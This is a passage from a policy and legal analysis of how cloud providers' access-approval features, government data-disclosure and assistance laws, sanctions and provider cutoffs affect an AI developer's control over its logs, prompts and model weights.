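| Court order that forbids notice | Never told | Never told | Never told |
| Rogue employee | Asked, if the employee uses the normal process; otherwise probably never told | Asked, if the employee uses the normal process; otherwise possibly never told | Told later, if the employee uses logged tools; otherwise never told |
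| Order from the provider's management | Never told, if management decides to bypass the feature | Never told, if management decides to bypass the feature | Never told, if management decides to bypass the feature |

The first four rows follow the providers' documentation fairly closely. The last two are inferences from how the features work, since neither provider describes what would happen if its own management wanted to bypass those controls.

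Google's answer in the abuse row is uncertain. Google has a reason code for reviews that it starts itself, and customers can choose to approve only requests that come from their own support tickets. But an emergency can override the customer's approval policy. Google defines emergencies to include urgent threats to its services or to any customer's content, so a serious enough abuse case could presumably qualify.

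A rogue employee could invent a reason for access and hope the customer approves it, or falsely claim an emergency. On Azure, a false emergency would avoid the Lockbox request. On Google Cloud, it would normally leave an "auto-approved" entry, which the customer could question. An employee who bypassed the access tools might leave the customer no record, but would still have to get past the provider's internal controls.

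### The provider enforces the gate and writes the log

A customer's refusal works because the provider's software enforces it. The provider also decides what counts as an emergency, writes the exclusions and produces the records customers use to check on it.

Microsoft tells Microsoft 365 customers that they can confirm it follows the approval process by comparing the emails they received about requests with the request history in their account. This would reveal some mistakes, such as a missing email. But Microsoft generates both records, so access that bypassed Lockbox would probably appear in neither.

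Google cryptographically signs each approval, and customers can supply their own signing key. The signature makes an approval harder to forge or alter, but it does not by itself force Google's software to check for an approval before opening the data. Customers can get stronger control over access by also controlling the encryption key and using Key Access Justifications, which requires Google to state a reason when it asks to use that key.

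The exclusions also make an empty log hard to interpret. It could mean that no employee accessed the customer's data, but it could also mean that a court forbade notice, an automated program read the data, or someone bypassed the logging system. Customers can learn a lot from an unexpected entry, but an empty log is only weak evidence that their data went unread.

Lockbox also does little about a provider's power to stop a customer's systems, because stopping them requires no access to customer data. Google lists suspending a virtual machine among the internal actions that can appear in Access Transparency logs. The customer might learn from the log why the machine stopped, but the log would not prevent the suspension.

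### The approvers are accounts in the provider's identity system

Each provider's software confirms that an account with the approver role has approved a request, but it can't directly confirm that the right person at the customer did so. Anyone who controls the identity service may therefore be able to approve requests by taking over an approver's account or appointing a new approver.

Microsoft says that a Microsoft 365 customer's Global Admins decide who can approve requests, and that only the customer manages the list of Global Admins. That is how it normally works, but the wrong person could gain control of the approvals if someone deceived the Microsoft team that restores lost Global Admin accounts, or if that team followed an improper order. Microsoft could also skip the recovery process and misuse its control of Entra ID directly.

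An attacker who exploited the actor-token flaw that Mollema found in 2025 could presumably have approved Lockbox requests or turned Lockbox off, but would have had more direct ways to reach the data.

Google's documentation shows that its staff have a comparable power. They can use internal administrative tools to set a customer's permissions, including the one Access Approval uses to recognize approvers. Google restricts these tools to authorized staff, and Access Transparency should normally record their use.

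Google also recognizes that an action from a customer's account may not come from the customer. Google Cloud's *Justification reason codes* describes a special label for requests to use an encryption key. Google applies it when a request comes from the customer's account but a Google administrator has reset the organization's root-access account in the past seven days. The warning is sensible, but it depends on Google's systems to apply the label.

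A customer's own signing key does not entirely solve this problem. The customer has to let Access Approval's service account sign with the key, so someone who took over an approver's account could probably still get a valid signature.

Even a genuine approver may have trouble judging a request, because they can see the reason for it but usually cannot predict what the engineer will do with the access. The Defense Department's digital escorts had a similar problem, although they could see each command.

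### The case for using them

These features are still useful because most staff access is for routine support. In these cases, Lockbox and Access Approval let customers refuse access they consider unnecessary, or move sensitive data before they let an engineer in. If nobody answers a request, the engineer does not get access.

Approval features also make some kinds of abuse riskier. An employee who uses the normal process to look at a customer's data has to give a reason, and the customer can check whether the reason matches a real ticket. A manager who wants secret access may need employees to misclassify the access or falsify records, and those records could later become evidence in a lawsuit.

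Miller's (2026) case for Lockbox, in *Azure Lockbox Helps Customers Control Data Access by Microsoft*, is mostly about this evidence. Miller, an analyst who covers Microsoft, advises customers to manage their encryption keys well first, and then to turn on Lockbox for the additional audit trail. The advice seems right, since Microsoft can bypass Lockbox for emergencies and legal demands.

Outside auditors can test the process in a way that an individual customer cannot. With access to the provider's internal records, they can take a sample of staff visits to customer data and check that each had an approval or a valid exception. If a fraction *f* of the visits broke the rules, a random sample of *n* would include at least one of them with probability of about

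1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1% of visits broke the rules, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one violation. If only one visit in 10,000 did, the chance would be about 3%. Audits like this are therefore much better at finding repeated violations than a single theft of a model's weights. They also depend on complete records, so they may miss access the provider never logged.

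Auditors examine some of these controls. Microsoft says that a SOC 1 report, a standard type of independent audit, covers Lockbox for Microsoft 365, and that SOC 2 audits cover its wider controls on staff access in Azure. *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), from the licensing consultancy SAMexpert, reports that in June 2026 Microsoft removed Lockbox from the list of Microsoft 365 compliance services in its contract terms. Lockbox still appears elsewhere in those terms, so Microsoft may have only reorganized them. SAMexpert considers it unclear whether the change affects Microsoft's audit commitments for Lockbox.

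Approval also takes time. Google Cloud warns that it may not meet its usual service guarantees for customers that use Access Approval, and it advises against the feature for projects that need rapid support. An AI developer might reasonably require approval for the systems that hold its weights and leave it off for a public website.

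## When can a government make a provider hand over customer data?

Customer Lockbox and Access Approval give customers no say when a government legally orders the provider to hand over their data. This is called compelled disclosure, and it applies to data the provider holds or controls. The three largest hyperscalers are all American, so US law matters most, and it has separate rules for criminal investigations and foreign intelligence. Criminal investigators rarely seem to take business customers' files from a cloud provider. Much less is public about intelligence orders.

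### The Stored Communications Act

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids companies that store or carry the public's data from disclosing its contents. It lists exceptions, including the legal orders that a provider must obey. Congress wrote the act when few people had email, but it also covers "remote computing services". The term means computer storage or processing offered to the public over a network, which fairly describes a modern cloud.

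Investigators can use three main instruments:

| Instrument | Who issues it | What investigators must show | What they can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | A grand jury, court or agency, usually without a judge's review | That the information is relevant | Basic account details, such as name, network address and means of payment |
| Court order | A judge | Specific facts suggesting that the information is relevant and material to a criminal investigation | Other records about the customer, such as detailed logs of account activity |
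| Warrant | A judge | Probable cause to believe that the data contains evidence of a crime | Contents, such as emails and files |

The Act's text still allows investigators to get some stored content without a warrant if they notify the customer. But in 2010 a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* that the Constitution requires a warrant for the contents of email. Microsoft's *Government Requests for Customer Data Report* says the company follows this ruling and requires a warrant, or its foreign equivalent, for any content. The protection of a cloud customer's files therefore depends partly on a ruling about email and on providers' willingness to apply it to other content.

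The U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* does not require investigators who obtain only records to tell the customer, so the customer depends on the provider for notice.

### From a server in Dublin to the CLOUD Act

In December 2013 a judge in New York issued a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails in a drug investigation. Microsoft stored the emails in Dublin and refused to hand them over, arguing that a US warrant did not apply to data in Ireland. The government replied that Microsoft's staff could retrieve the emails without leaving the United States. A federal appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016, and the Supreme Court heard the government's appeal in February 2018.

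Congress settled the matter the next month by passing the CLOUD Act. The government obtained a new warrant under the act, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case as moot.

Under the new rule, *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records* in the U.S. Code, a provider must preserve or disclose data within its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (Hemmings, Srinivasan and Swire, 2020) explains that this test replaced the data's location as the deciding factor. An American AI company therefore gains little protection from U.S. orders by storing its files in a hyperscaler's Frankfurt data center.

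The CLOUD Act does not define "control". In ordinary lawsuits, some US courts ask whether a company has a legal right to obtain the data, and others ask whether it can obtain the data in practice. The difference could matter if a provider's foreign subsidiary holds the data and has been set up to resist its parent's orders. The Act can also apply to foreign companies. Microsoft describes it as covering providers with "minimum contacts" with the United States, so a European cloud company with enough American business might have to comply.

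### A narrow right to object

The CLOUD Act gave providers a new way to challenge orders, but few customers can benefit from it. Within 14 days, a provider can ask a court to cancel or narrow the order if it reasonably believes both that:

- the customer is not a US person and does not live in the United States
- disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a foreign country that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States.

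The court must also decide that the interests of justice favor the provider. A US developer's data fails the first condition. A French developer's data currently fails the second, since only the United Kingdom and Australia had agreements when Microsoft published its latest report. The United States had announced negotiations with Canada and the European Union.

Providers can still make the older arguments that an order is too broad or improperly issued, or that a court should respect a conflicting foreign law under a doctrine called comity. No test for comity guarantees a result, so the provider's chances depend heavily on the judge.

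The agreements also help foreign investigators. Congress's findings in the U.S. Code's *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access* (2018) present them as a way to resolve conflicts between countries' laws. Previously, a British detective who wanted emails from an American company usually had to go through both governments, because the Stored Communications Act barred the company from handing them over directly. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* explains that an agreement lets the detective use familiar domestic procedures without the other country's law blocking disclosure. The agreements cover serious crime, and foreign governments cannot use them to target people or companies in the United States. Microsoft received between 500 and 999 British orders for content under such an agreement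 in the first half of 2025.

### Two common errors

Under the CLOUD Act, US officials send a demand to the provider, whose staff check it, collect the data and send it back. The provider's lawyers therefore have a chance to object before it hands over any data. The Act does not give officials direct access to providers' servers, although critics sometimes say it does. Microsoft says it handles these demands through a secure portal and gives no government direct or unfettered access.

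The Act also creates no new duty to decrypt data. Microsoft calls it "encryption neutral", and the agreements with other countries cannot require providers to be able to decrypt. But this helps a customer only if the provider lacks the key. For most cloud storage, the provider holds the key by default and can hand over the data in readable form.

A provider may also have to hand over encryption keys. In early 2025, the FBI served Microsoft with a warrant for the recovery keys to three laptops in Guam, Forbes reported in *Microsoft Gave FBI Keys To Unlock Encrypted Data, Exposing Major Privacy Flaw* (2026). Investigators suspected fraud in the island's Covid unemployment program. The laptops used BitLocker, Microsoft's disk encryption software, and their recovery keys were stored in Microsoft's cloud.

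Microsoft gave the FBI the BitLocker keys and has confirmed that it can do so under a warrant, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Shared BitLocker Keys With FBI, Raising Privacy Fears* (2026). It receives about 20 such requests a year and often cannot comply because the user never uploaded a key. CyberInsider's *Microsoft quietly gave FBI access to BitLocker encryption keys* describes the Guam case as the first publicly known example.

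Microsoft says in its transparency report that it does not give governments "Microsoft's encryption keys". This is consistent with the Guam case only if the phrase means keys that belong to Microsoft, not keys it stores for customers. Microsoft also says in the report that it stores customers' keys by default in most cases. An AI developer should therefore ask who holds each of its keys, not just whether its files are encrypted. If customers keep their own keys, the provider has less to disclose.

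### Section 702 and foreign intelligence

Intelligence agencies have used a different law to collect foreigners' communications from American providers. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) works in three steps, which the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) sets out:

1. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence write procedures for choosing targets and for handling and searching the data.
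2. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which mostly works in secret, reviews the procedures and can approve surveillance for up to a year.
3. The government directs providers to assist. It can target non-Americans whom it reasonably believes to be abroad, and does not need a court order for each one.

*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025. The agencies are not allowed to target Americans, but they do collect messages between Americans and the targets.

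In 2024 Congress widened the range of companies that had to assist. The old definition already included hyperscalers because, as the law firm ZwillGen explained, it covered telephone companies and remote computing services. Congress added other service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. The Brennan Center, a policy institute that campaigns for limits on surveillance, argued that an early version could apply to almost every American business. It quoted Marc Zwillinger, who had advised the surveillance court in the case behind the change, as saying that the drafters had chosen overly broad language because they would not name the kind of company they wanted to cover.

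The final law exempted some businesses, such as hotels and restaurants. A statement in the Congressional Record (2024) says that Congress intended the new wording to cover only the type of company in that court case, and that very few companies fit that description. The type is secret, though The New York Times reported that the case concerned a data center. Restore the Fourth's *Scope of FISA Sec 702 ECSP provision narrowed but remains classified* indicates that the definition has since narrowed, but outsiders still cannot check it.

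This limits what an AI developer could gain by leaving its hyperscaler. If it put its own servers in a rented data hall, the government might be able to give orders to the landlord instead. But a landlord who supplies only power and cooling would have much less to hand over, particularly if the developer encrypted its disks and network traffic.

Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, but surveillance under it continues. In March, the court reportedly approved a year of collection, and the law keeps existing orders and directives in force until their own expiry dates. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, gives the last date as March 17, 2027. Defense One (2026) questioned whether agencies could add new targets during this period and whether companies would keep complying.

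The second doubt is probably minor. Providers keep their protection from lawsuits when they obey an existing directive, and the court can hold them in contempt if they refuse. In 2008 the court ruled that directives issued under an earlier law remained enforceable after that law expired. Even the Brennan Center, a critic of section 702, says that a company that stopped complying would be flouting settled law.

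In late November, some senior Democrats were pushing to renew section 702 before the new Congress arrives, possibly as part of the annual defense bill. Senator Ron Wyden and others opposed renewal without major reforms, and Wyden has long wanted a warrant requirement for searches of Americans' messages. If section 702 is not renewed, the government will generally need a court order for each target once the current approval ends. To get one, it will have to meet a much stricter standard by showing probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

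### Orders that the customer never hears about

The FBI can also demand basic subscriber information with a national security letter, which needs no judge's approval. It cannot use one to get the contents of files or messages. The FBI can forbid the provider to mention the letter by certifying that disclosure might endanger national security, an investigation or someone's safety.

In a criminal case, a judge can similarly order a provider to keep a demand secret, for example if disclosure would probably lead a suspect to flee or destroy evidence. Microsoft received 1,823 of these secrecy orders in the second half of 2025, attached to 32% of the US legal demands it received. According to Microsoft, recipients of FISA orders may never disclose that an order exists.

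Gag orders also make it harder for customers to defend themselves. Microsoft says it notifies business customers of a demand unless the law forbids it. When the law does forbid it, only Microsoft can contest the demand. Microsoft has challenged secrecy orders successfully, but it has less at stake than the customer and may not know why a particular file is sensitive. A Microsoft compliance lawyer, for example, probably would not recognize the name of the storage folder that holds an AI developer's best model.

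### What the transparency reports count

Criminal investigators rarely ask for business customers' data, and they get it about half the time. According to Microsoft's *Enterprise Disclosures to Law Enforcement*, the company received 190 requests worldwide about enterprise customers in the second half of 2025, compared with 27,412 about consumers. In 96 cases, the request was withdrawn, or Microsoft rejected it, had no data or redirected investigators to the customer. Microsoft had to disclose content in 45 cases and other records, such as network addresses, in 49.

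None of these disclosures involved content that a business, government or school kept in Azure. In the previous half-year, one of 168 requests led to such a disclosure. Microsoft says a hacker had created that data in the customer's account, and that the customer agreed to the disclosure.

This is fairly strong evidence that police do not routinely collect companies' cloud files from Microsoft. The figures leave out a good deal, though:

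- **Intelligence orders.** Microsoft counts these separately, in ranges that the law prescribes, and publishes them at least six months late. In the first half of 2025 it received between 0 and 499 FISA orders for content, which affected between 33,500 and 33,999 accounts. It does not say how many belonged to businesses. If only 1% did, that would be about 335 accounts.
- **Smaller customers.** An organization generally counts as an enterprise if it buys more than 50 "seats" for a service such as Microsoft 365, or has an Azure subscription. A small research group that uses only email may count as a consumer.
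- **Importance.** One request might cover a single mailbox or a company's most valuable file, and each adds one to the total.
- **Redirected requests.** If investigators go to the customer and get the data there, Microsoft records a successful redirection.

Google and Amazon also publish figures that separate their cloud businesses from their consumer services, but the companies' categories differ, so their totals are hard to compare. Amazon said in 2025 that AWS had not given the US government any business or government customer's content stored outside the United States since it began reporting that figure in 2020. Microsoft has handed over such content several times. Its figures for the second half of 2025 include three non-US enterprise customers whose data was stored abroad, and those for the first half include five. The difference may reflect the companies' products more than their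 policies, since Microsoft runs email for many organizations and investigators often want email.

### Microsoft France under oath

In 2025 a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned Microsoft about these laws. It summoned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, and Pierre Lagarde, its technical director for the public sector, for June 10 (French Senate, *Convocation*, 2025).

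When asked, Carniaux said he could not guarantee under oath that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to US authorities without France's explicit agreement, PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access* reports. He also said that Microsoft demands a precise justification for each request, contests those it considers unfounded, and had not yet had to hand over a European company's data. But it would obey a valid order. ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* quotes him as saying, "If we are compelled, we provide the data".

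The testimony got a lot of attention, though Carniaux could hardly have answered differently. The CLOUD Act had applied to data in Europe for seven years, and no American provider can promise to disobey it.

Carniaux's assurance about European companies is harder to reconcile with Microsoft's published figures. In the same half-year as the hearing, Microsoft gave US law enforcement content belonging to an enterprise customer in the EU that was a US government contractor. In the following six months, it handed over content belonging to another customer in the EU or a neighboring EFTA country. The first disclosure may have come after the hearing, or Carniaux may have meant something narrower. Either way, European companies can no longer rely on a record of no such disclosures.

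### Other governments' powers

The European Union now has a comparable power. Under its e-evidence rules, which took effect in August 2026, authorities in one member state can order a provider's office or legal representative in another to produce data for a criminal case. The provider normally has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency. The Government of Ireland notes that the rules cover cloud hosting and apply to any provider that serves users in the EU, wherever it is based.

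These orders also apply wherever the data is stored, which is the feature of the CLOUD Act that Europeans have criticized most. An American provider could therefore receive a European order for content that US law forbids it to disclose. The EU rules let the provider object on that ground, and a court then decides whether to uphold the order. An agreement between the EU and the United States could remove many of these conflicts.

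China's powers are broader. Its National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with the state's intelligence work, and lets intelligence agencies ask them for help without approval from an independent court. Outsiders know little about how often the agencies use the law or what happens to companies that refuse.

A developer that rents from providers in several countries may therefore expose its data to demands from more governments. Splitting the data so that no provider holds a usable copy would help, but keeping a full copy with each provider would increase the exposure.

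### An AI developer's logs, prompts and weights

A government that wants an AI developer's data can usually serve a legal demand on the developer directly. It has more reason to go to the cloud provider if it wants to keep an investigation secret or expects the developer to resist. What it could get from the provider depends on the type of data.

Logs are probably the easiest customer data to obtain. The provider keeps its own records of when accounts signed in, from which addresses, and which machines they started. In the United States, investigators can get such records without a warrant. The logs could show which employees work with the weights and when a large training run began, but they would not reveal a model's capabilities.

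Users' prompts and the model's answers are content, so criminal investigators would normally need a warrant to get them. A cloud provider that sells access to the model through its own service may hold copies of the prompts. Intelligence agencies could also seek a foreign target's prompts under a section 702 directive that is still in force. The provider can disclose only data that is already stored or that it can still collect, so a developer reduces its exposure by deleting prompts early.

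It is much less certain that a government can make a cloud provider hand over a model's weights, and there seems to be no public example of one demanding them. A court could plausibly decide that the Stored Communications Act covers weights. The Act protects the contents of communications and lets the government compel their disclosure, and a file of numbers that no one has sent to anyone is an odd fit for that category. But the Act's rules for remote computing, written in 1986, also cover material that a provider's computers create by processing what a customer sent, which describes training a model in a rented cloud quite well.

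Investigators would also need a legitimate reason. They might get a warrant to seize a model's weights as evidence if they suspected that its developer had trained it on stolen trade secrets. A government that simply wanted to run the model would not have grounds for a warrant. Foreign-intelligence law might let the government obtain a foreign developer's files, since the developer's employees could be lawful targets. Microsoft notes that a presidential directive forbids using section 702 for industrial espionage or to give American companies a commercial advantage. A president could change that directive, and officials might argue that examining a rival country's strongest model is a matter of national security.

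Wrongly making a provider hand over a model's weights would be unusually hard to remedy. If a court later finds that police should not have read someone's email, it can exclude the evidence from a trial, but a copy of the weights keeps working regardless of the ruling.

Finally, the provider has to be able to produce the file, which it can do if it holds both the stored weights and the key. If the only readable copy is in the memory of a server that AWS designed to keep its own operators out, it is unclear whether AWS "controls" that copy in the legal sense. AWS could presumably reach it by writing new firmware, but no court appears to have decided whether an order to disclose data can require a provider to rebuild its system first.

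## Can a government make a provider change or cut off a service?

A government that wanted to remove an AI developer's safeguard would usually need the cloud provider to change a running system, for example by routing users' requests around a misuse classifier, rather than hand over data. The CLOUD Act does not authorize such orders, known as compelled alteration. Other laws might, but courts have rarely tested them. Governments have clearer powers to make a provider stop serving a customer, and providers sometimes cut customers off without an order.

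### The All Writs Act and the locked iPhone

The All Writs Act of 1789 lets US federal courts issue orders they need to exercise their other powers. For example, a court that has issued a search warrant can use the act to make a third party help with the search. In 1977 the Supreme Court upheld an order that made the New York Telephone Company help the FBI record the numbers dialed from two phones. The Court considered how closely the company was connected to the investigation, how much the work would burden it, and whether the FBI could manage without its help.

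In February 2016 a magistrate judge in California used the act to order Apple to help the FBI unlock an iPhone. It belonged to the employer of a man who, with his wife, had killed 14 people in San Bernardino. The FBI had a warrant, but the phone might erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. The judge told Apple to write software that would turn off this feature, remove the delays between guesses, and let the FBI enter guesses by computer. Only Apple could do this, because iPhones reject system software without Apple's signature.

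Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. It argued that Congress had never let courts make a company weaken its own product and that forcing Apple to write code would violate its right to free speech. The government answered that the burden was small for a company of Apple's size and that Apple could keep the software on its own premises.

No higher court decided who was right. The day before the hearing in March, the government said an outside party might have found a way into the phone, and a week later it dropped the case because it had the data. In a Brooklyn drug case, a different magistrate judge had refused a similar request. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that this judge thought the government wanted a power Congress had chosen not to give. The government asked a district judge to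 overrule the decision, then withdrew its request after someone supplied the passcode. Magistrate judges' rulings do not bind other courts, so neither case settled the legal question.

A cloud provider might find it harder to refuse than Apple did. Apple had sold the phone years earlier, but a cloud provider still runs the customer's machines, and rerouting some traffic could take much less work than rewriting an operating system. AWS's Nitro servers, like iPhones, accept only signed software, so AWS could not easily argue that someone else should do the job. But the All Writs Act only helps a court carry out an order it already has the power to make, such as a search warrant, so it would not help officials who simply wanted to use a model without its safeguards.

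### Duties to help with surveillance

Surveillance laws also require companies to help. The US wiretap statute lets a judge order a provider to give investigators the "technical assistance" they need to intercept communications, with as little interference to its service as possible.

A federal appeals court considered the limits of this duty in 2003. The FBI had been listening to conversations in a car through its built-in emergency call system, which the customer could not use while the FBI listened. The court held that this was more than a minimum of interference, so the company did not have to help. A provider could use the ruling to resist a change that would break a customer's system, but it would be less useful against a secret change that exposed the customer's data while everything appeared to work.

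Section 702 directives similarly require "assistance" with collecting foreigners' communications, but the law does not specify whether this includes weakening encryption. In 2017 US officials told Senator Wyden they had not so far asked the surveillance court to force a provider to weaken encryption. They also said they did not need the court's approval before asking a provider for such help, so if a provider agreed, there would be no public ruling.

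### Britain's notice to Apple

British law addresses changes to a service more directly. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the home secretary can give a telecommunications operator a technical capability notice. *The Ticker Tape* (Keenan and Basri, 2026) explains that a notice makes the operator build and maintain the ability to help when a warrant arrives, but does not itself authorize surveillance. This can include the ability to remove encryption that the operator has applied. The operator can ask for a review and then appeal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court for national security cases. The operator must not reveal the notice without the home secretary's permission.

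In early 2025 The Washington Post reported that Britain had given Apple such a notice. It concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting for iCloud backups and files that keeps the encryption keys on users' devices, so Apple cannot read the data. The notice reportedly required Apple to be able to provide access to this data worldwide. Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain and challenged the order.

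In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a "back door" that would have given it access to Americans' data. The Financial Times reported in October that Britain had issued a new order in September. Keenan and Basri infer that the British government either replaced the notice or substantially changed it under American pressure. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought another in July 2026.

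On November 19, 2026, in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others*, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal rejected the government's argument that even confirming it had given Apple a notice would damage national security. The tribunal then confirmed that the government had done so. According to Keenan and Basri, no court had previously confirmed a specific surveillance order against the government's wishes.

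The notice's contents are still secret, and the tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful. The three judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), wrote that the parties were aiming for a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Users outside Britain could still turn on Advanced Data Protection as of November 21, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

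In *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, Martin (2026) quotes a government spokesperson as saying that the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help police and intelligence agencies. That description is hard to apply to accounts with Advanced Data Protection, which Apple already could not read. Martin thinks Apple effectively complied by withdrawing the setting in Britain.

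Apple's response let British users see that they had lost a safeguard. If a provider had secretly weakened the encryption instead, users would have believed it was intact, and the secrecy rule would have forbidden the provider to correct them. The rule can be quite strict. For example, two members of the US Congress told the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the vice president and the attorney general but not Congress.

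The 2016 act defines telecommunications operators broadly enough to include companies that offer cloud storage, so a hyperscaler could also receive a notice. The power to require decryption covers protection that the operator applied, which is one reason for an AI developer to encrypt its most sensitive files itself before uploading them.

### The Defense Production Act

The US Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Rozenshtein separates two powers in its first part, Title I:

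- **Priority.** The government can require a company to fill its order before anyone else's. Agencies use this power regularly, including for software and IT services.
- **Compelled contracts and allocation.** The president can make a company accept an order, and can allocate materials, services and facilities on conditions the president considers necessary. The government rationed aluminum and copper this way during the Korean War, but has rarely used the allocation power since.

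The main dispute is whether the act can force a company to supply something it does not already make. Some federal agencies have said it can. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military's highest appeals court, argues that Congress would have needed to say so clearly. A federal regulation lets companies reject orders for products they do not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

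This question is harder for software because it is often unclear when a changed product becomes a new one. Suppose an AI developer's contract forbids customers to use its model for mass surveillance. If the government demanded the same model without that restriction, it could argue that it wanted an existing product on different terms, and the act's language about conditions would support that argument. The developer could answer that the restriction is part of the service and that it doesn't sell an unrestricted version to anyone. Rozenshtein finds neither argument conclusive but thinks the breadth of the allocation power may favor the government.

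An order to retrain the model so that it no longer refused such work would be harder to defend. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, though the government could point out that the act's definition of services includes the "development" of critical technology. Courts have also become skeptical of agencies that claim broad powers under vague laws. And if choosing how a model behaves is a form of expression, forced retraining might violate the First Amendment, a question that courts have not settled.

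The act could also affect an AI developer through its cloud provider. A priority order for computing power would be fairly ordinary, since hyperscalers routinely rent out machines, and it could delay the developer's own work. The act protects companies from liability for obeying such orders, so the developer probably could not recover damages from the provider. An order to alter the developer's model or classifier would be much more unusual, because cloud providers do not normally sell altered versions of their customers' systems.

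Title I is temporary. The extension in force in early 2026 ran only through September, so later orders depend on Congress having renewed it. The government may not need to issue an order, because a credible threat can be enough to change a company's behavior. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported that the Pentagon threatened to use the act against Anthropic in February 2026, though Lawfare says the Pentagon apparently dropped the threat within days.

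### Sanctions and the prosecutor's email

Sanctions give the US government a more direct way to stop a service. When the president sanctions a foreign person or organization, American companies generally may not provide services to them, and those that do risk fines or criminal charges. The provider must work out for itself which services to stop.

On February 6, 2025, President Trump authorized sanctions over the International Criminal Court's investigations of the United States and Israel. The court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, was the first person sanctioned. In May, the Associated Press, citing court staff, reported that Microsoft had canceled Khan's email address (Quell, 2025, *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work*). Khan had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

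Microsoft (2025) replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services "to the ICC", but in the same statement acknowledged a process "that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official from Microsoft services". Both versions may therefore be accurate, with the court remaining a customer and Khan losing his account. Microsoft did not say in the statement who had disconnected him.

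Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice president, told the British Parliament in February 2026 that the court had decided to cut Khan off (Business and Trade Committee, *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU*, 2026). One member objected that Microsoft had been obliged to follow the sanctions and that Khan had lost access because of what Microsoft did. Milward began his reply with "We did", then repeated that the court controls its own users' accounts.

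It is hard to tell from this whether Microsoft left the court a real choice. If the court disconnected Khan to protect everyone else's service, the sanctions worked because the court depended on Microsoft, even if no one at Microsoft changed his account.

Sanctions do not always have this effect. Trump later sanctioned four of the court's judges, JusticeInfo reports, and according to The Forward, Microsoft did not cut off the four officials sanctioned after Khan. Microsoft said it had met with the court and changed its policies to protect customers from geopolitical tensions. The Forward describes these changes as unspecified, which makes it hard for other customers to predict how Microsoft would treat them. The court has decided to replace Microsoft's software with openDesk, an open-source alternative, according to Scottish Legal News' *ICC to ditch Microsoft following US sanctions*.

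Milward also told the committee that Microsoft would defend government customers in US courts "all the way to the extreme end". That promise is useful, but a provider usually has to obey an order while contesting it, unless a judge suspends it. An AI developer outside government would need to check whether its own contract contains a similar promise.

Congress can go further and forbid companies to host a particular service. In 2024 it passed a law that banned American companies from hosting TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law on January 17, 2025, and TikTok went offline in the United States the next day. It returned within a day, after Trump promised not to penalize the companies that supported it, although the law remained in force.

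Sanctions mainly threaten foreign AI developers, because the U.S. president's emergency economic powers apply to foreign interests. An American developer is more at risk from a law like the TikTok ban, a dispute over its contracts, or its provider's own decisions.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

Providers can also cut off governments. On August 6, 2025, The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence service, had used Microsoft's Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls collected through mass surveillance. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate.

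In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Smith (2025), told employees on September 25 that the company had disabled a set of services to a unit of Israel's defense ministry. Smith presented this as an ordinary business decision: "Like every company, we decide what products and services to offer".

Microsoft made this decision without reading any recordings. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* says that the investigators looked only at Microsoft's own business data and that no one opened the ministry's files. The data included evidence of how much storage the ministry used in the Netherlands and which AI services it bought, and it supported parts of The Guardian's report. Microsoft's terms of service prohibit uses that facilitate mass surveillance of civilians, so it disabled the cloud storage and AI services concerned and kept supplying others.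 Encryption would not have protected the unit's access, because Microsoft could rely on records it produced itself.

Microsoft gave the ministry a chance to show that it had followed the terms, but Microsoft still decided whether it had. Many people would welcome the decision, but an AI developer is subject to the same kind of power, and its provider may also be a competitor. The Guardian's intelligence sources, quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF’s access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*, said the unit planned to move its data to AWS. A customer that can move quickly loses much less when a provider cuts it off, but very few companies could supply the computing a large AI developer needs.

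### Pressure without an order

Officials can often get what they want from a provider without a formal order. Hyperscalers sell a great deal to governments. In 2022, the US Defense Department chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to share cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion. Hyperscalers also need export licenses to install advanced AI chips in some countries, and security clearances for sensitive work. A government can delay a license or choose another supplier, and it may have an ordinary reason to do so. The provider might then drop a customer or weaken a safeguard to improve the relationship.

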